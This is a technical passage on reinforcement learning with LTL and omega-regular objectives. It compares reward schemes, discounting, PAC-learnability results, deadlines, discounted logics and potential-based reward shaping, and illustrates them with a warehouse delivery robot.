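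Learners for limit-average reward need a different way to keep their value estimates bounded. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, by Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, describes one called differential Q-learning. It keeps a running estimate of the average reward per step and subtracts it from each reward, so an action's value measures how much better or worse than average it is. The convergence proof requires the environment to be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. A warehouse can be communicating even if its product with the delivery machine is not. A scraped robot can drive back to its dock, but the delivery machine stays in *collided*, and no action leads back to *carrying*.

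Kazemi and colleagues note that setting gamma very close to 1 weakens the contraction, which makes learning slower and less stable, and that the gamma a task needs depends on the unknown environment. A gamma this close to 1 can also make the differences in value between actions too small for a neural network to resolve. In the two-aisle example, a gamma of 0.995 gives the right ranking, but the returns are 0.878 and 0.896, so the learner has to detect a difference of 0.018 to make a choice that changes the satisfaction probability by 0.09.

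### Rare but endless

Maximising average reward also fails for some formulas. The formula G F d requires a robot to keep delivering packages forever, but a machine that gives a reward of 1 per delivery measures how often the robot delivers. Hahn and colleagues make a similar point. A policy that is certain to succeed once every ten steps is more likely to satisfy the formula than one that, with probability 0.5, succeeds at every step and otherwise never succeeds, but its average reward is 0.1 rather than 0.5.

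A more complex machine cannot fix this if it reads only labels, as Alur and colleagues prove for "infinitely often b". A finite machine that keeps reading the same label must eventually enter a cycle. Its average reward on any cycle where b always holds must be higher than on any cycle where b never holds, or it would already get simple cases wrong. There are finitely many such cycles, so there is a smallest gap in average reward between the two kinds. If the environment repeatedly drives the machine round a b-free cycle a million times and then produces one b, the run satisfies the formula, but its average reward is almost that of the b-free cycle. A single gamble that leads to b at every step with probability 0.999, and to b never occurring again otherwise, can therefore earn more, although it is less likely to satisfy the formula.

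This result does not rule out a machine that also reads the environment's states and is built for one particular environment. Alur and colleagues listed whether such a machine exists as an open problem.

### Rewards built from the acceptance rule

Several groups attached rewards directly to the automaton's acceptance rule before anyone knew when maximising those rewards would maximise the chance of meeting the specification. Sadigh and colleagues did this in 2014 with deterministic Rabin automata. They gave each pair of state sets in the acceptance rule its own reward function, with a positive reward for the set that a run must keep visiting and a larger negative reward for the set that it must eventually avoid. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then the best policy for one of these reward functions also satisfies it with probability 1, provided gamma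 is high enough and the negative reward is large enough.

Hahn and colleagues found two counterexamples. One is a grid of four cells in which the agent must settle in either of two good cells and never enter a bad one. From the start, a move leads to one good cell with probability p and to the other with probability 1 − p. Moving once and then staying put satisfies the formula with probability 1. But each good cell belongs to a different Rabin pair, so each reward function rewards only one of them. An agent that lands in the unrewarded cell moves on and risks entering the bad one. The two reward functions lead to satisfaction probabilities of 1/(2 − p) and 1/(1 + p), which are both 2/3 if p is 1/2. The other counterexample has a single pair and no negative rewards. A risky action leads to more frequent rewards, so if its chance of success is above 1/2, it earns more than an action that is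 certain to satisfy the formula.

Limit-deterministic Büchi automata avoid the problem with pairs because they have only one set of accepting states to visit infinitely often. They do not remove the frequency problem by themselves. According to Alur and colleagues, the scheme of Hasanbeig and colleagues gives a fixed reward for every visit to an accepting state and does not always preserve optimality when gamma is below 1. Moving gamma closer to 1 does not fix this, because the return then increasingly reflects how often the run visits accepting states.

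**A lottery at every accepting step.** Hahn and colleagues' own solution adds one extra state, a sink, to the product. At every accepting transition, the run jumps to the sink with probability 1 − zeta, where zeta is slightly below 1, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the sink. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions enters the lottery infinitely often and wins with probability 1, however far apart the entries are. A run with only a few accepting transitions will probably never win. If f is the expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its long-term behaviour, then

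satisfaction probability ≤ probability of reaching the sink ≤ satisfaction probability + (1 − zeta) · f.

The policy with the highest reward is therefore also the most likely to meet the specification if (1 − zeta) · f is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the runner-up. If that gap is 0.01 and f is 20, zeta has to be above 0.9995. But f and the gap both depend on the transition probabilities, which are unknown during learning, so we can't calculate how high to set zeta.

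Hahn and colleagues tested the effect with two chains of states. The wrong chain had accepting transitions all the way along but ended in a part of the environment with none, so it violated the formula. The right chain had no accepting transitions until the end and satisfied the formula. With low values of zeta, Q-learning gave both chains the same value, because a run along the wrong chain almost always won the lottery before reaching the end. With 20 accepting transitions, the chance of winning is still 88% at a zeta of 0.9 and 18% at 0.99. The estimate for the wrong chain did not fall to its true value of 0 until zeta reached 0.9999. In theory any zeta would have been enough, since the right chain satisfies the formula with probability 1, but the difference was too small to show in the learner's estimates.

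A high zeta also delays the reward. At 0.9999, a run passes an average of 10,000 accepting transitions before it reaches the sink. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* identifies the resulting long episodes as the method's main drawback and replaces the random move to the sink with biased discounting. The agent collects a small reward at each accepting transition, and the program discounts only at those steps.

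**Two discount factors.** Bozkurt and colleagues use a similar idea but discount everywhere. At accepting states, the agent receives a reward of 1 − gamma₁ and the program discounts by gamma₁. At all other states there is no reward, and the program discounts by gamma₂, which is closer to 1. If every state is accepting, the return is

(1 − gamma₁) · (1 + gamma₁ + gamma₁² + …) = 1.

If there are only k accepting visits, the return is at most 1 − gamma₁ᵏ. If the visits continue forever but are rare, the steps between them reduce the return very little. With gamma₁ at 0.99 and gamma₂ at 0.99999, the policy that succeeds every ten steps has a value of about 0.99, and the policy that succeeds either at every step or never has a value of 0.5, so the ranking now agrees with the formula.

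For the until reading, however, this scheme still has the original problem. The robot reaches *delivered* after 5 or 20 steps, each discounted by gamma₂, and then collects a total of 1. The returns are the same as at the start of this section, so gamma₂ has to be above 0.9937. The lottery avoids this problem here because the robot enters it only after delivering, and the probability of reaching the sink is 0.90 or 0.99 for any zeta, but the learner then has to work without discounting.

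Descriptions of these schemes can leave out the conditions on their guarantees. *Mungojerrie* (2021), a paper on the software that grew out of Hahn and colleagues' work, lists six sources of reward schemes and notes that one scheme may lead to sub-optimal strategies, while the others guarantee the highest satisfaction probability. But the lottery's guarantee holds only if zeta is above an unknown threshold, and Alur and colleagues point out the same condition for Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme. A learner can also do well on the reward without doing well on the formula. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that a bounded number of samples is enough to learn a nearly optimal policy for Bozkurt and colleagues' reward, although no bound is enough for LTL formulas about endless runs.

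### Bounds on the parameters

An engineer who knows something about the environment can calculate safe values. Shao and Kwiatkowska show how in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*. Their reward generalises Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme by adding a counter for accepting visits, so that the reward can start small and rise as the run looks more promising. Two parameters have to be right, the largest reward U and the discount factor gamma for steps without a reward. These values are sufficient:

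U = 1 / C₁ and gamma = 1 − 1 / (C₁ · N + C₂)

Here C₁ is the expected number of accepting visits before a run settles into failure, C₂ is the expected number of non-accepting states before it settles into success, and N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits after that. In one test environment, C₁ and C₂ are at most 10 and N is 1, so U = 0.1 and gamma = 0.95 are enough.

If the engineer knows only the number of states and the smallest transition probability, Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest dividing the first by the second to get an upper limit for C₁ and C₂, and using the number of states as the upper limit for N. The two aisles have 26 states (the dock, 4 positions in the short aisle, 19 in the long one, the drop-off point and a state for collisions). If the long aisle's risk is the same at each step, the smallest probability is about 0.0005. The limit for C₁ and C₂ is then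 52,000, and gamma is about 0.9999993. This value is safe, but it is far closer to 1 than the 0.9937 the task needs, so learning would be correspondingly slow.

In other environments, the suggested limit is too low. For example, suppose an environment tosses a fair coin until it gets three heads in a row and then fails permanently. It has 4 states and a smallest probability of 1/2, so the limit is 8. But getting three heads in a row takes 14 tosses on average, so if all the states before the failure are accepting, C₁ is well above 8. When a run must get through many unlikely steps in a row and each miss sends it back to the start, C₁ grows exponentially with the number of steps. The formulas for U and gamma still hold, but an engineer needs a better way to estimate their inputs.

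Shao and Kwiatkowska's experiments are unusually direct because they used the model checker PRISM to compute each learned policy's exact satisfaction probability. They ran each experiment 100 times with U at 0.1 and gamma at 0.99. In the test environment just mentioned, where some easily found accepting states lead to a dead end, Hasanbeig and colleagues' method did not converge to the best policy, while the methods of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues converged to it slowly. Shao and Kwiatkowska's own method also missed the best policy when they raised U to 0.5 or lowered gamma to 0.9. Setting U to 0.01 or gamma to 0.995 did no harm, which suggests that in small environments there is some room to set U lower or gamma higher than necessary.

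### Rewarding a routine instead of an event

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) settled an open problem posed by Alur and colleagues. It gives an optimality-preserving translation from any omega-regular specification, including every LTL formula, to a limit-average reward machine. The translation has no parameter to set.

For some tasks, the reward needs memory. For example, a car might have to visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step, it can stay where it is (action a) or drive to the station and back (action b). A car that visits once and then repeats action a forever completes the task, while a car that only ever repeats action a fails. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, both cars have the same long-run average reward, so it cannot distinguish success from failure, even if the designer knows all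 the transition probabilities. A reward machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

In the general case, the machine has to reward success that recurs forever, regardless of how frequently it recurs. Le and colleagues do this by rewarding a routine, which they call an "accepting simple end component". A routine is a set of product states with one fixed action for each, such that a robot following these actions never leaves the set, keeps returning to all of its states, and thereby satisfies the automaton's acceptance rule. For G F d, one routine might be to drive to the shelf, pick up a package, drive to the drop-off point and deliver it. The machine gives a reward of 1 at every step of the routine, so the average reward is 1 whether a round takes 10 steps or 1,000.

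The actions must be fixed because a robot rewarded simply for being in a state that belongs to a routine could stand next to the drop-off point forever and collect the full reward without delivering anything. So the machine assigns one routine in advance to each state that belongs to at least one, and once the robot deviates from the fixed action, it receives no reward for the rest of the run.

To find the routines, the designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. The machine then needs only one more state than the automaton. Le and colleagues then remove this requirement too. Their full machine records every transition seen so far in the run and works out the routines from that record. It may be wrong for a while. Suppose a forklift occasionally pushes the robot out of its routine and into a dead end, but has not done so yet. The machine gives a reward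 of 1 per step for a routine that will eventually fail. If the robot keeps repeating the routine, then with probability 1 the forklift will eventually push it out, and the machine will correct its record. The mistaken rewards cover only a finite number of steps, so they don't affect the long-run average.

Le and colleagues prove that a policy's average reward is never higher than its satisfaction probability, and that the two have the same highest achievable value. A policy within 0.01 of the best average reward is therefore also within 0.01 of the best satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues' definition does not require this guarantee, but learners need it because they rarely find the exact optimum.

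The result does not contradict the impossibility proof for "infinitely often b", because a machine of routines reads states and actions as well as labels. It therefore has to be rebuilt for each floor plan, whereas the delivery machine works in any warehouse where d and c can be detected. A machine of routines can also be very large. A product with 50 possible transitions allows 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) different records, although a single run can reach only some of them.

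### Correct from some unknown round onwards

A translation to limit-average reward is useful only if a program can learn the best policy for that reward. Existing convergence proofs assumed that the environment is communicating, or something similar, which is generally not true of Le and colleagues' products. Le and colleagues therefore give an algorithm that uses discounted reward and works in rounds. In round k, it sets the discount factor gamma to 1 − 1/k and uses a standard method to find a policy whose discounted return is within 1/k of the best, failing with probability at most 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Once gamma is high enough and the error small enough, every successful round produces a policy that is also best for the long-run average.

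In the two aisles, gamma passes the threshold of 0.9937 in round 158. If the short aisle's risk were 2%, the threshold would be higher, and gamma would pass it only around round 1,480. The learner cannot tell from the round number whether gamma has passed the threshold, because the threshold depends on the risks it is trying to learn. Le and colleagues therefore guarantee that the policy will be optimal from some round onwards, without saying which. They note that no algorithm could give a general bound on the time needed, because limit-average reward is not PAC-learnable.

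In a March 2026 paper, Kazemi and colleagues take a more practical route by considering only absolute liveness specifications, such as G F d, which no finite beginning of a run can violate or make harder to satisfy. For these, they construct reward machines that keep the product communicating, so Differential Q-learning converges and the robot can learn over a single lifetime without being reset. In their experiments, this worked in continuing tasks where earlier methods failed.

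Neither reading of the delivery sentence belongs to this class, because a single collision at the wrong time permanently violates both. Kazemi and colleagues point out that putting F in front of any LTL formula turns it into an absolute liveness specification, but this changes the task. F ((F d) and (G not c)) allows any finite number of collisions, as long as a delivery follows the last one. In a communicating environment, the best achievable probability of satisfying an absolute liveness specification is always 0 or 1, so the restriction also removes choices like the one between the two aisles, where 0.90 is weighed against 0.99.

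The same paper describes a way to account for speed without a step penalty. The learner maximises an ordinary average reward, such as deliveries per hour, but only among the policies with the highest probability of satisfying the specification. The specification always comes first, so the engineer does not have to choose a weight. This method is suitable if no time saving would justify a lower probability of success, but not if the engineer would accept a few more collisions to save fifteen steps on every trip.

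## Which specifications can be learned from finite data

Le and colleagues' algorithm finds the best policy from some round onwards, but an engineer needs to know how good the policy is when training stops. The usual standard is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. The engineer chooses an error, epsilon, and a failure probability, delta. A task is PAC-learnable if some algorithm, in every environment, produces a policy within epsilon of the best one after N samples, with probability at least 1 − delta. N may depend on epsilon, delta and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

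Discounted reward meets this standard, but most LTL objectives do not. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning there is a fixed number of steps H after which every run has either satisfied or violated it for good. "No collision in the first two steps" is finitary. Neither reading of the delivery sentence is finitary, because a robot still carrying the package after a million steps may yet deliver it.

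### Two environments that look the same

The proof uses two environments, each of which can be pictured as a gate with two buttons. The robot at the gate presses one button per step. Each press of one button opens the gate to the drop-off point with a small probability p, and each press of the other locks it forever with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens and the robot can press again. The left button opens the gate in environment A, and the right button opens it in environment B. A robot that keeps pressing the correct button delivers with probability 1, and one that keeps pressing the wrong button never delivers.

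The learner can tell A from B only after it has seen the gate open or lock. The probability that N presses show nothing is at least (1 − p) to the power N. In that case the learner has the same data in both environments, and since no policy is close to the best in both, it fails at least half the time in one of them. Its failure probability there is at least half of (1 − p)ᴺ, so keeping it below delta requires

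N ≥ log(2 · delta) / log(1 − p).

For a delta of 5%, this is 230 presses if p is 1%, about 2,300 if p is 0.1%, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Any N the engineer picks will be too small if p is small enough. The result holds even if the learner can choose any starting state.

Yang and colleagues extend this to every non-finitary formula by showing that each has a run whose verdict can still change at any time. For the until reading, that run is an endless trip without a delivery, and a delivery at any moment would make it a success. For the always reading, it is an endless period without a collision after the delivery, and a collision at any moment would make it a failure. The waiting state in front of the gate can then represent the endless part, and the two buttons the possible outcomes. Alur and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on transforming specifications, independently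 proved the narrower result that no algorithm has such a guarantee for "always" or "eventually" tasks.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for all environments and does not imply that every LTL task is hard. In the two-aisle example, a hundred trips along each aisle would identify the safer one with a probability of over 99%. But the engineer knows that this is enough trips only because the example gives the risks.

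Yang and colleagues also ran three existing algorithms on the two-button environment and on a second environment from earlier work. In the two-button environment, they used five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001 and 21 sample sizes between 10 and 100,000, and estimated how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best. One of the algorithms was the method with two discount factors from *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019). For each p, its success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increased, but the rise took more samples when p was smaller. The other two algorithms behaved similarly.

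The lower bound that Yang and colleagues prove on the number of samples grows only in proportion to 1/p. They describe this growth as exponential, which is how it looks when p shrinks by a constant factor from one test to the next. The experiments could not prove the theorem, because it also covers algorithms that nobody has written yet, but they show that the problem already appears when p is 0.001, which is not especially rare for a collision.

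### Why discounted reward escapes

Under discounting, an event too rare to show up in the data usually comes too late to matter. Yang and colleagues (2023) turn this observation into a general condition. They call an objective, meaning a function that gives every run a number, uniformly continuous if, for every epsilon, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps get values within epsilon of each other.

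Satisfying "eventually d" fails this condition because two runs can be identical for a million steps, after which one delivers and gets 1 while the other never delivers and gets 0. The discounted return of the delivery machine meets the condition. At a gamma of 0.99, a delivery at step 459 is worth 0.99⁴⁵⁹, just under 0.01, so nothing from that step on can change the value by more than that.

Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable if only the number of samples matters. The proof scores each run by its first H steps, with an arbitrary fixed ending attached, and includes the history so far in the state. This produces a fixed-length task, for which PAC algorithms already exist. Implementing this method also requires calculating H, which is possible if the objective is computable, meaning that a program can approximate a run's value to any precision after reading finitely many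 steps. Yang and colleagues show that computability implies continuity, so only computability needs checking.

The condition covers both the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues and reward machines with discounted return. It is sufficient but not necessary, though Yang and colleagues conjecture that it applies to most of the learnable objectives in the literature. Their 2023 definition is more lenient than the earlier one because it requires only that N be finite, not that it grow moderately with the size of the problem. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with H, so a PAC-learnable task can still be far from learnable in practice.

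The guarantee applies to the discounted objective, and raising gamma to bring that objective closer to the formula weakens the guarantee. If the short aisle's risk is 2%, the long aisle needs a gamma of 0.9993, which gives a horizon of about 6,600 steps. At a gamma of 0.9999, the horizon is about 46,000 steps, and it grows without limit as gamma approaches 1.

An engineer who wants a guarantee for the formula itself must either know more about the environment or accept a weaker guarantee. Yang and colleagues mention algorithms that work if someone supplies the smallest transition probability, and one that reports an upper bound on its error after a given time. That bound can be 1, which gives no information. The remaining options change the specification.

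### Deadlines

Adding a deadline makes the until reading finitary. If the robot has to deliver within K steps and avoid collisions until it delivers, the first K steps determine whether a run succeeds. The deadline acts like a time bound in signal temporal logic, and its length affects which aisle the robot should take. A deadline of 10 steps rules out the long aisle, while one of 30 steps leaves enough time for either aisle and favours the long one.

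The deadline also removes the problem with the gate. If p is one in 100,000, even the correct button has only a 0.0003 probability of opening the gate within 30 steps. For an epsilon of 0.01, either button is therefore close enough to optimal, and the learner does not have to find out which one is correct.

The "always" reading needs two bounds, a deadline for the delivery and a limit on how long the robot must avoid collisions. Without the second, "never collide" would still cover an infinite future. If both bounds are 30 steps, a robot that hits a shelf at step 31 passes. Bounds also change the meaning of tasks that repeat forever. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, by Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), points out that on finite runs "again and again p" and "from some point on, always p" both mean that p holds at the last step.

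An automaton has to count steps to enforce a deadline. For the until reading with a deadline of K steps, it has K + 2 states: one for each number of steps so far from 0 to K − 1, one for success and one for failure. A deadline of 10 steps therefore needs 12 states and a deadline of 30 needs 32, compared with 3 states without a deadline. If a step takes one second, a one-hour deadline needs 3,602 states. When several deadlines start at different times, their state counts multiply. Tracking three packages that each have to arrive within 30 steps of their own pickup takes about 30,000 combinations of states.

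The value is still a probability. If the verifier returns 0.99 for the long aisle, 99 trips in 100 end in a collision-free delivery within 30 steps. The engineer must choose the deadline, and between 5 and 19 steps that choice determines which aisle has the higher value. But a warehouse manager can confirm or correct a 30-step deadline, unlike a gamma of 0.9937.

### Logics in which late success counts for less

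The logic can also include discounting, so that the specification itself values an earlier delivery more highly. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003), in *Discounting the future in systems theory*, argue that for a system that never stops, a possible bug in the distant future is less troubling than one today. Their theory replaces the yes-or-no properties of ordinary verification with values between 0 and 1, and includes discounted counterparts of the omega-regular properties.

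These values come from fixpoint equations, in which the value of a state depends on the values of the states that follow. For the until reading, a state has value 1 if the robot has just delivered, 0 if it has collided, and otherwise gamma times the expected value of the next state under the best action. A program can set every value to 0 and apply the equations repeatedly. The errors then shrink as they do in discounted Q-learning.

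De Alfaro and colleagues derive two properties that plain LTL lacks in this setting: a small change in the system changes the values only slightly, and a program can compute the values to any precision. To see why the first property matters, suppose a forklift hits a robot in a parking spot with a probability of one in 100,000 per step. In LTL, the probability of never having a collision is 0 in this spot and 1 in a spot with no forklifts. At a gamma of 0.99, the discounted values are 0.999 and 1.

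A later paper, *Model checking discounted temporal properties* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2005), extends the idea to CTL, a logic in which every temporal operator applies to either all or at least one of a state's possible futures. It defines two ways of evaluating discounted formulas, one based on runs and one on fixpoints, and gives algorithms for both. The two are equivalent for ordinary CTL but not for the discounted logic. A learner and a verifier that share a formula must therefore also use the same method of evaluation, or the formula can have two values.

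Discounted versions of LTL give a value to each whole run, which fits a task such as the delivery better. In *Discounting in LTL* (2014), Almagor, Boker and Kupferman introduced one for ordinary model checking and proved that model checking stays decidable for any set of discounting functions. Their logic can also express more than discounted CTL, according to *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017), which proposes its own discounted logic for reinforcement learning.

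Alur and colleagues adapt Almagor and colleagues' logic to environments with unknown probabilities. If p first holds at step n, discounted "eventually p" has the value gammaⁿ, and if p first fails at step n, discounted "always p" has the value 1 − gammaⁿ. "Or" takes the larger of two values and "and" the smaller. For the delivery task at a gamma of 0.99, this gives:

| Run | Until reading | Always reading | Satisfies the always reading in plain LTL? |
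|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers at step 5, never collides | 0.951 | 0.951 | yes |
| Delivers at step 20, never collides | 0.818 | 0.818 | yes |
| Delivers at step 5, collides at step 8 | 0.951 | 0.077 | no |
| Delivers at step 5, collides at step 301 | 0.951 | 0.951 | no |
| Collides at step 3, delivers at step 5 | 0 | 0.030 | no |
| Delivers and collides at step 69 | 0.500 | 0.500 | no |

The collision does not lower the fourth run's score. Because it happens at step 301, "always not c" still has a value above the delivery's 0.951, and "and" takes the smaller of the two. If the delivery happens at step 20, collisions from step 170 onward do not affect the score. In this logic, a specification meant to say "never collide" therefore mainly penalizes early collisions.

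The last run is the best possible if the robot cannot deliver without hitting something at the drop-off point. Every policy then has probability 0 of satisfying the plain LTL specification. Under discounted LTL, the best policy is to wait about 69 steps, until 0.99ⁿ falls to one half, and then deliver with a collision. Alur and colleagues describe this trade-off between two competing goals in general, and note that the robot needs more memory to count the steps as gamma approaches 1.

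If operators in the same formula have different discount factors, even unlimited counting can be necessary. In Alur and colleagues' example, an agent waits in one place for a random time and then chooses how long to stay in the next. The best length of stay depends on how long the wait was, and there is no upper limit to either. They summarise what is known as follows:

| Objective | Memory for the best policy | Computing it from known probabilities | Nearly optimal policy from a bounded number of samples |
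|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | finite | possible | impossible |
| Discounted LTL, several discount factors | can be infinite | open problem | possible |
| Discounted LTL, one discount factor | finite | possible | possible |
| Reward machine, discounted return | finite | possible | possible |

Learning can be easier than computing, as in the second row, because it only has to get within epsilon. A program can therefore ignore everything after step log(epsilon) / log(gamma), which is again 459 for an epsilon of 0.01. Alur and colleagues' proof then adds the whole sequence of labels so far to the state. Two propositions give four possible labels per step, and so up to 4⁴⁵⁹ sequences (about 10²⁷⁶). The proof establishes that a bound exists, but nobody could run the algorithm on such a task.

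### Is one logic compact and the other too large?

Delgrange claims that the discounted logic of de Alfaro and colleagues keeps much of LTL's expressiveness while being PAC-learnable and efficient to compute, and that it could make rewards compact. Delgrange says the alternative, turning specifications into reward machines, produces "extremely large structures" that hinder verification. The source cited for the first claim is Delgrange's own 2024 doctoral dissertation, and the source for the second is the paper by Alur and colleagues.

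That paper gives a reward machine for every discounted LTL formula with a single discount factor, and the machine's discounted return equals the formula's value exactly. The machine for "or" runs the machines for both parts side by side and records how far one is ahead, divided by gammaᵗ after t steps. Once this scaled lead reaches 1, the other part can no longer catch up, and only the machine that is ahead keeps running. The machine for "and" works the same way but takes the smaller value. The theorem guarantees that the machine is finite, but not that it is small.

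The machine's size depends heavily on the formula. For the until reading, the three states of the delivery machine are enough. Under the always reading, if the robot delivers at step 5, the machine has to keep counting until step 301, because a collision before then would still reduce the value. If the robot delivers at step 6, the machine has to count until step 283. Each combination of delivery step and current step leads to different future rewards, so each needs its own state. Together with the cases in which a collision comes before the delivery, this makes more than 15,000 states at a gamma of 0.99 and more than 1.6 million at 0.999. The same formula with both bounds set to 459 steps needs about 920 states. Delgrange's concern about size is therefore justified for this formula, which has only two temporal operators, though not for every formula.

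The claim that the older logic is learnable is also plausible. If small errors in the transition probabilities cause only small errors in the values, a learner can estimate the probabilities from data and compute the values from those estimates. The equations are also compact, because they need only one value per state for each temporal operator and no automaton.

But this compactness limits what the logic can express. Discounted CTL evaluates "eventually d" and "always not c" separately, averages each over all runs and then takes the smaller average. Suppose a robot delivers at step 5 and crashes at step 6 in half of its runs, and stays in its dock in the other half. The averages are 0.475 for "eventually d" and 0.529 for "always not c", so the policy gets 0.475, although no run succeeds. Discounted LTL combines the two within each run and gives the policy 0.03. An engineer could avoid the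 problem by first tracking the task with an automaton, but would then have to count the automaton's states too.

So the small representation and the large one describe different tasks. For the until reading, both logics need very little, so the choice between them hardly matters.

### What the certificate then states

With a discounted specification, the learner and the verifier agree again. No translation into discounted reward preserves the best policy for plain LTL, but a discounted specification needs no translation because the reward equals its value. Both programs value the short aisle at 0.856 and the long aisle at 0.810, so both prefer the short one. A certificate that the learned policy is the best for its specification would be correct, even though the robot would collide on one trip in ten.

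The number on the certificate combines safety and speed. The long aisle gets 0.810 with a collision risk of 1%, and a five-step aisle with a risk of about 15% would get the same number. The earlier requirement of at least 0.95 now also limits delivery time, since even a robot that never collides can meet it only by delivering within about five steps. Both aisles therefore fail, and the long one fails because of its length.

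Under the until reading, the value is still useful as a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. Each successful run counts for at most 1 and each failed run for 0, so a value of 0.810 means that the probability of a collision-free delivery is at least 0.810, though it may be much higher, such as 0.99. Under the always reading, the value is not a lower bound, because runs with a collision can also have a high value. For example, a robot that waits 69 steps and then delivers with a collision every time has a value of 0.5 and a satisfaction probability of 0.

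The verifier could also report the ordinary satisfaction probability, which is 0.90 for the short aisle. The engineer would then see the risk, but the learner maximised a different number.

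## Adding guidance for the learner without changing the task

The delivery machine gives its only reward at the drop-off point, so a robot that has never reached it has no reward to learn from. If an untrained robot picks one of two moves at random at each step, and a wrong move ends the attempt, it gets through the short aisle about once in 32 attempts and the long aisle about once in a million, leaving collisions aside. Until the first delivery, every Q-learning update computes 0 + gamma · 0 and changes nothing. After that delivery, only the estimate for the last move is above zero, and each further delivery carries the value back by one step, so the robot needs at least 20 deliveries in the long aisle before the estimate at the dock changes.

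Researchers have tried adding reward along the way, replacing the reward with a graded score, and rewriting the specification in more detail. All of these can speed up learning, but some also change which policy is best.

### Extra reward that cancels out

If an engineer gave the robot a bonus of 0.1 for every step towards the drop-off point, the best policy would be never to deliver. With gamma at 0.99, and again ignoring collisions, a trip down the long aisle earns about 2.6 in total. A robot that steps forward and back forever collects the bonus every second step, for a total of about 5.

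Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known faults of this kind to the form of the bonus and give a form that is safe. The engineer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

gamma · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

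[gamma · Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + gamma · [gamma · Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + gamma² · [gamma · Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term gamma · Φ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the same goes for every later state except the last. After T steps, what remains is

gammaᵀ · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In an endless run, the first term shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. The second term is the same for every policy because every run starts in the same state. All returns therefore shift by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. The robot that rocks back and forth now loses on each step back what it gained on the step forward. For limit-average reward, the engineer can use Φ(s′) − Φ(s), whose sum stays bounded and so adds nothing to the long-run average.

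Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it by a positive factor, can make a worse policy look best unless the engineer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result by characterising all the changes that are harmless for a given task.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a Q-learner that receives the extra shaping reward makes the same updates as one that receives no extra reward but starts with the potentials as its initial estimates. Shaping therefore acts as a first guess that the learner can correct with experience.

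However, the guarantee applies to the reward, not the formula. With a gamma of 0.99, the delivery machine assigns a value of 0.856 to the short aisle and 0.810 to the long one. Shaping shifts both values by the same amount, so the learner still ends up in the short aisle, perhaps sooner.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end

When an episode ends after T steps, shaping leaves an extra term in the return, gammaᵀ · Φ(s_T), that depends on when and where the run stopped. Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, removes this term by setting the potential of every terminal state to zero.

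Even a constant potential does harm without this rule. Suppose Φ is −5 in all states, including *delivered* and *collided*. Every step then adds 0.05 to the reward until the episode ends. A robot that stays parked in its dock collects about 5 over time, while one that takes the long aisle collects only about 0.9 in extra reward and 0.8 for the delivery, so parking scores higher than delivering. If the potential is zero in the terminal states, the last move of the delivery run adds 5, which makes up for the extra reward the robot loses by ending the episode.

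### Potentials from the reward machine

Someone still has to choose the potentials. Camacho and colleagues calculate them from the reward machine alone, by pretending that the learner can pick whichever transition it likes. The program sets the value v of every machine state to 0 and then repeats the update

v(u) = the largest value of (reward + gamma · v(u′)) over all transitions from u to u′

until nothing changes. For the delivery machine, *delivered* and *collided* stay at 0. From *carrying*, the best transition is a delivery, which pays 1, so v(carrying) = 1.

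Camacho and colleagues then use the negative of this value, Φ = −v, as the potential. The sign makes a large difference to the individual rewards. At a gamma of 0.99, the robot receives the following totals, including the machine's own reward:

| Step | With Φ = −v | With Φ = v |
|---|---|---|
| Still carrying | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Delivery | 2 | 0 |
| Collision | 1 | −1 |

With the negative sign, a collision gives a reward of 1. Colliding is still no better in the long run than staying in *carrying* forever, which gives 0.01 per step and also adds up to 1. Camacho and colleagues point out the same effect in an example where a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on decorations. The robot receives 0.9 for stepping on a decoration at the start, but can't receive any reward afterwards.

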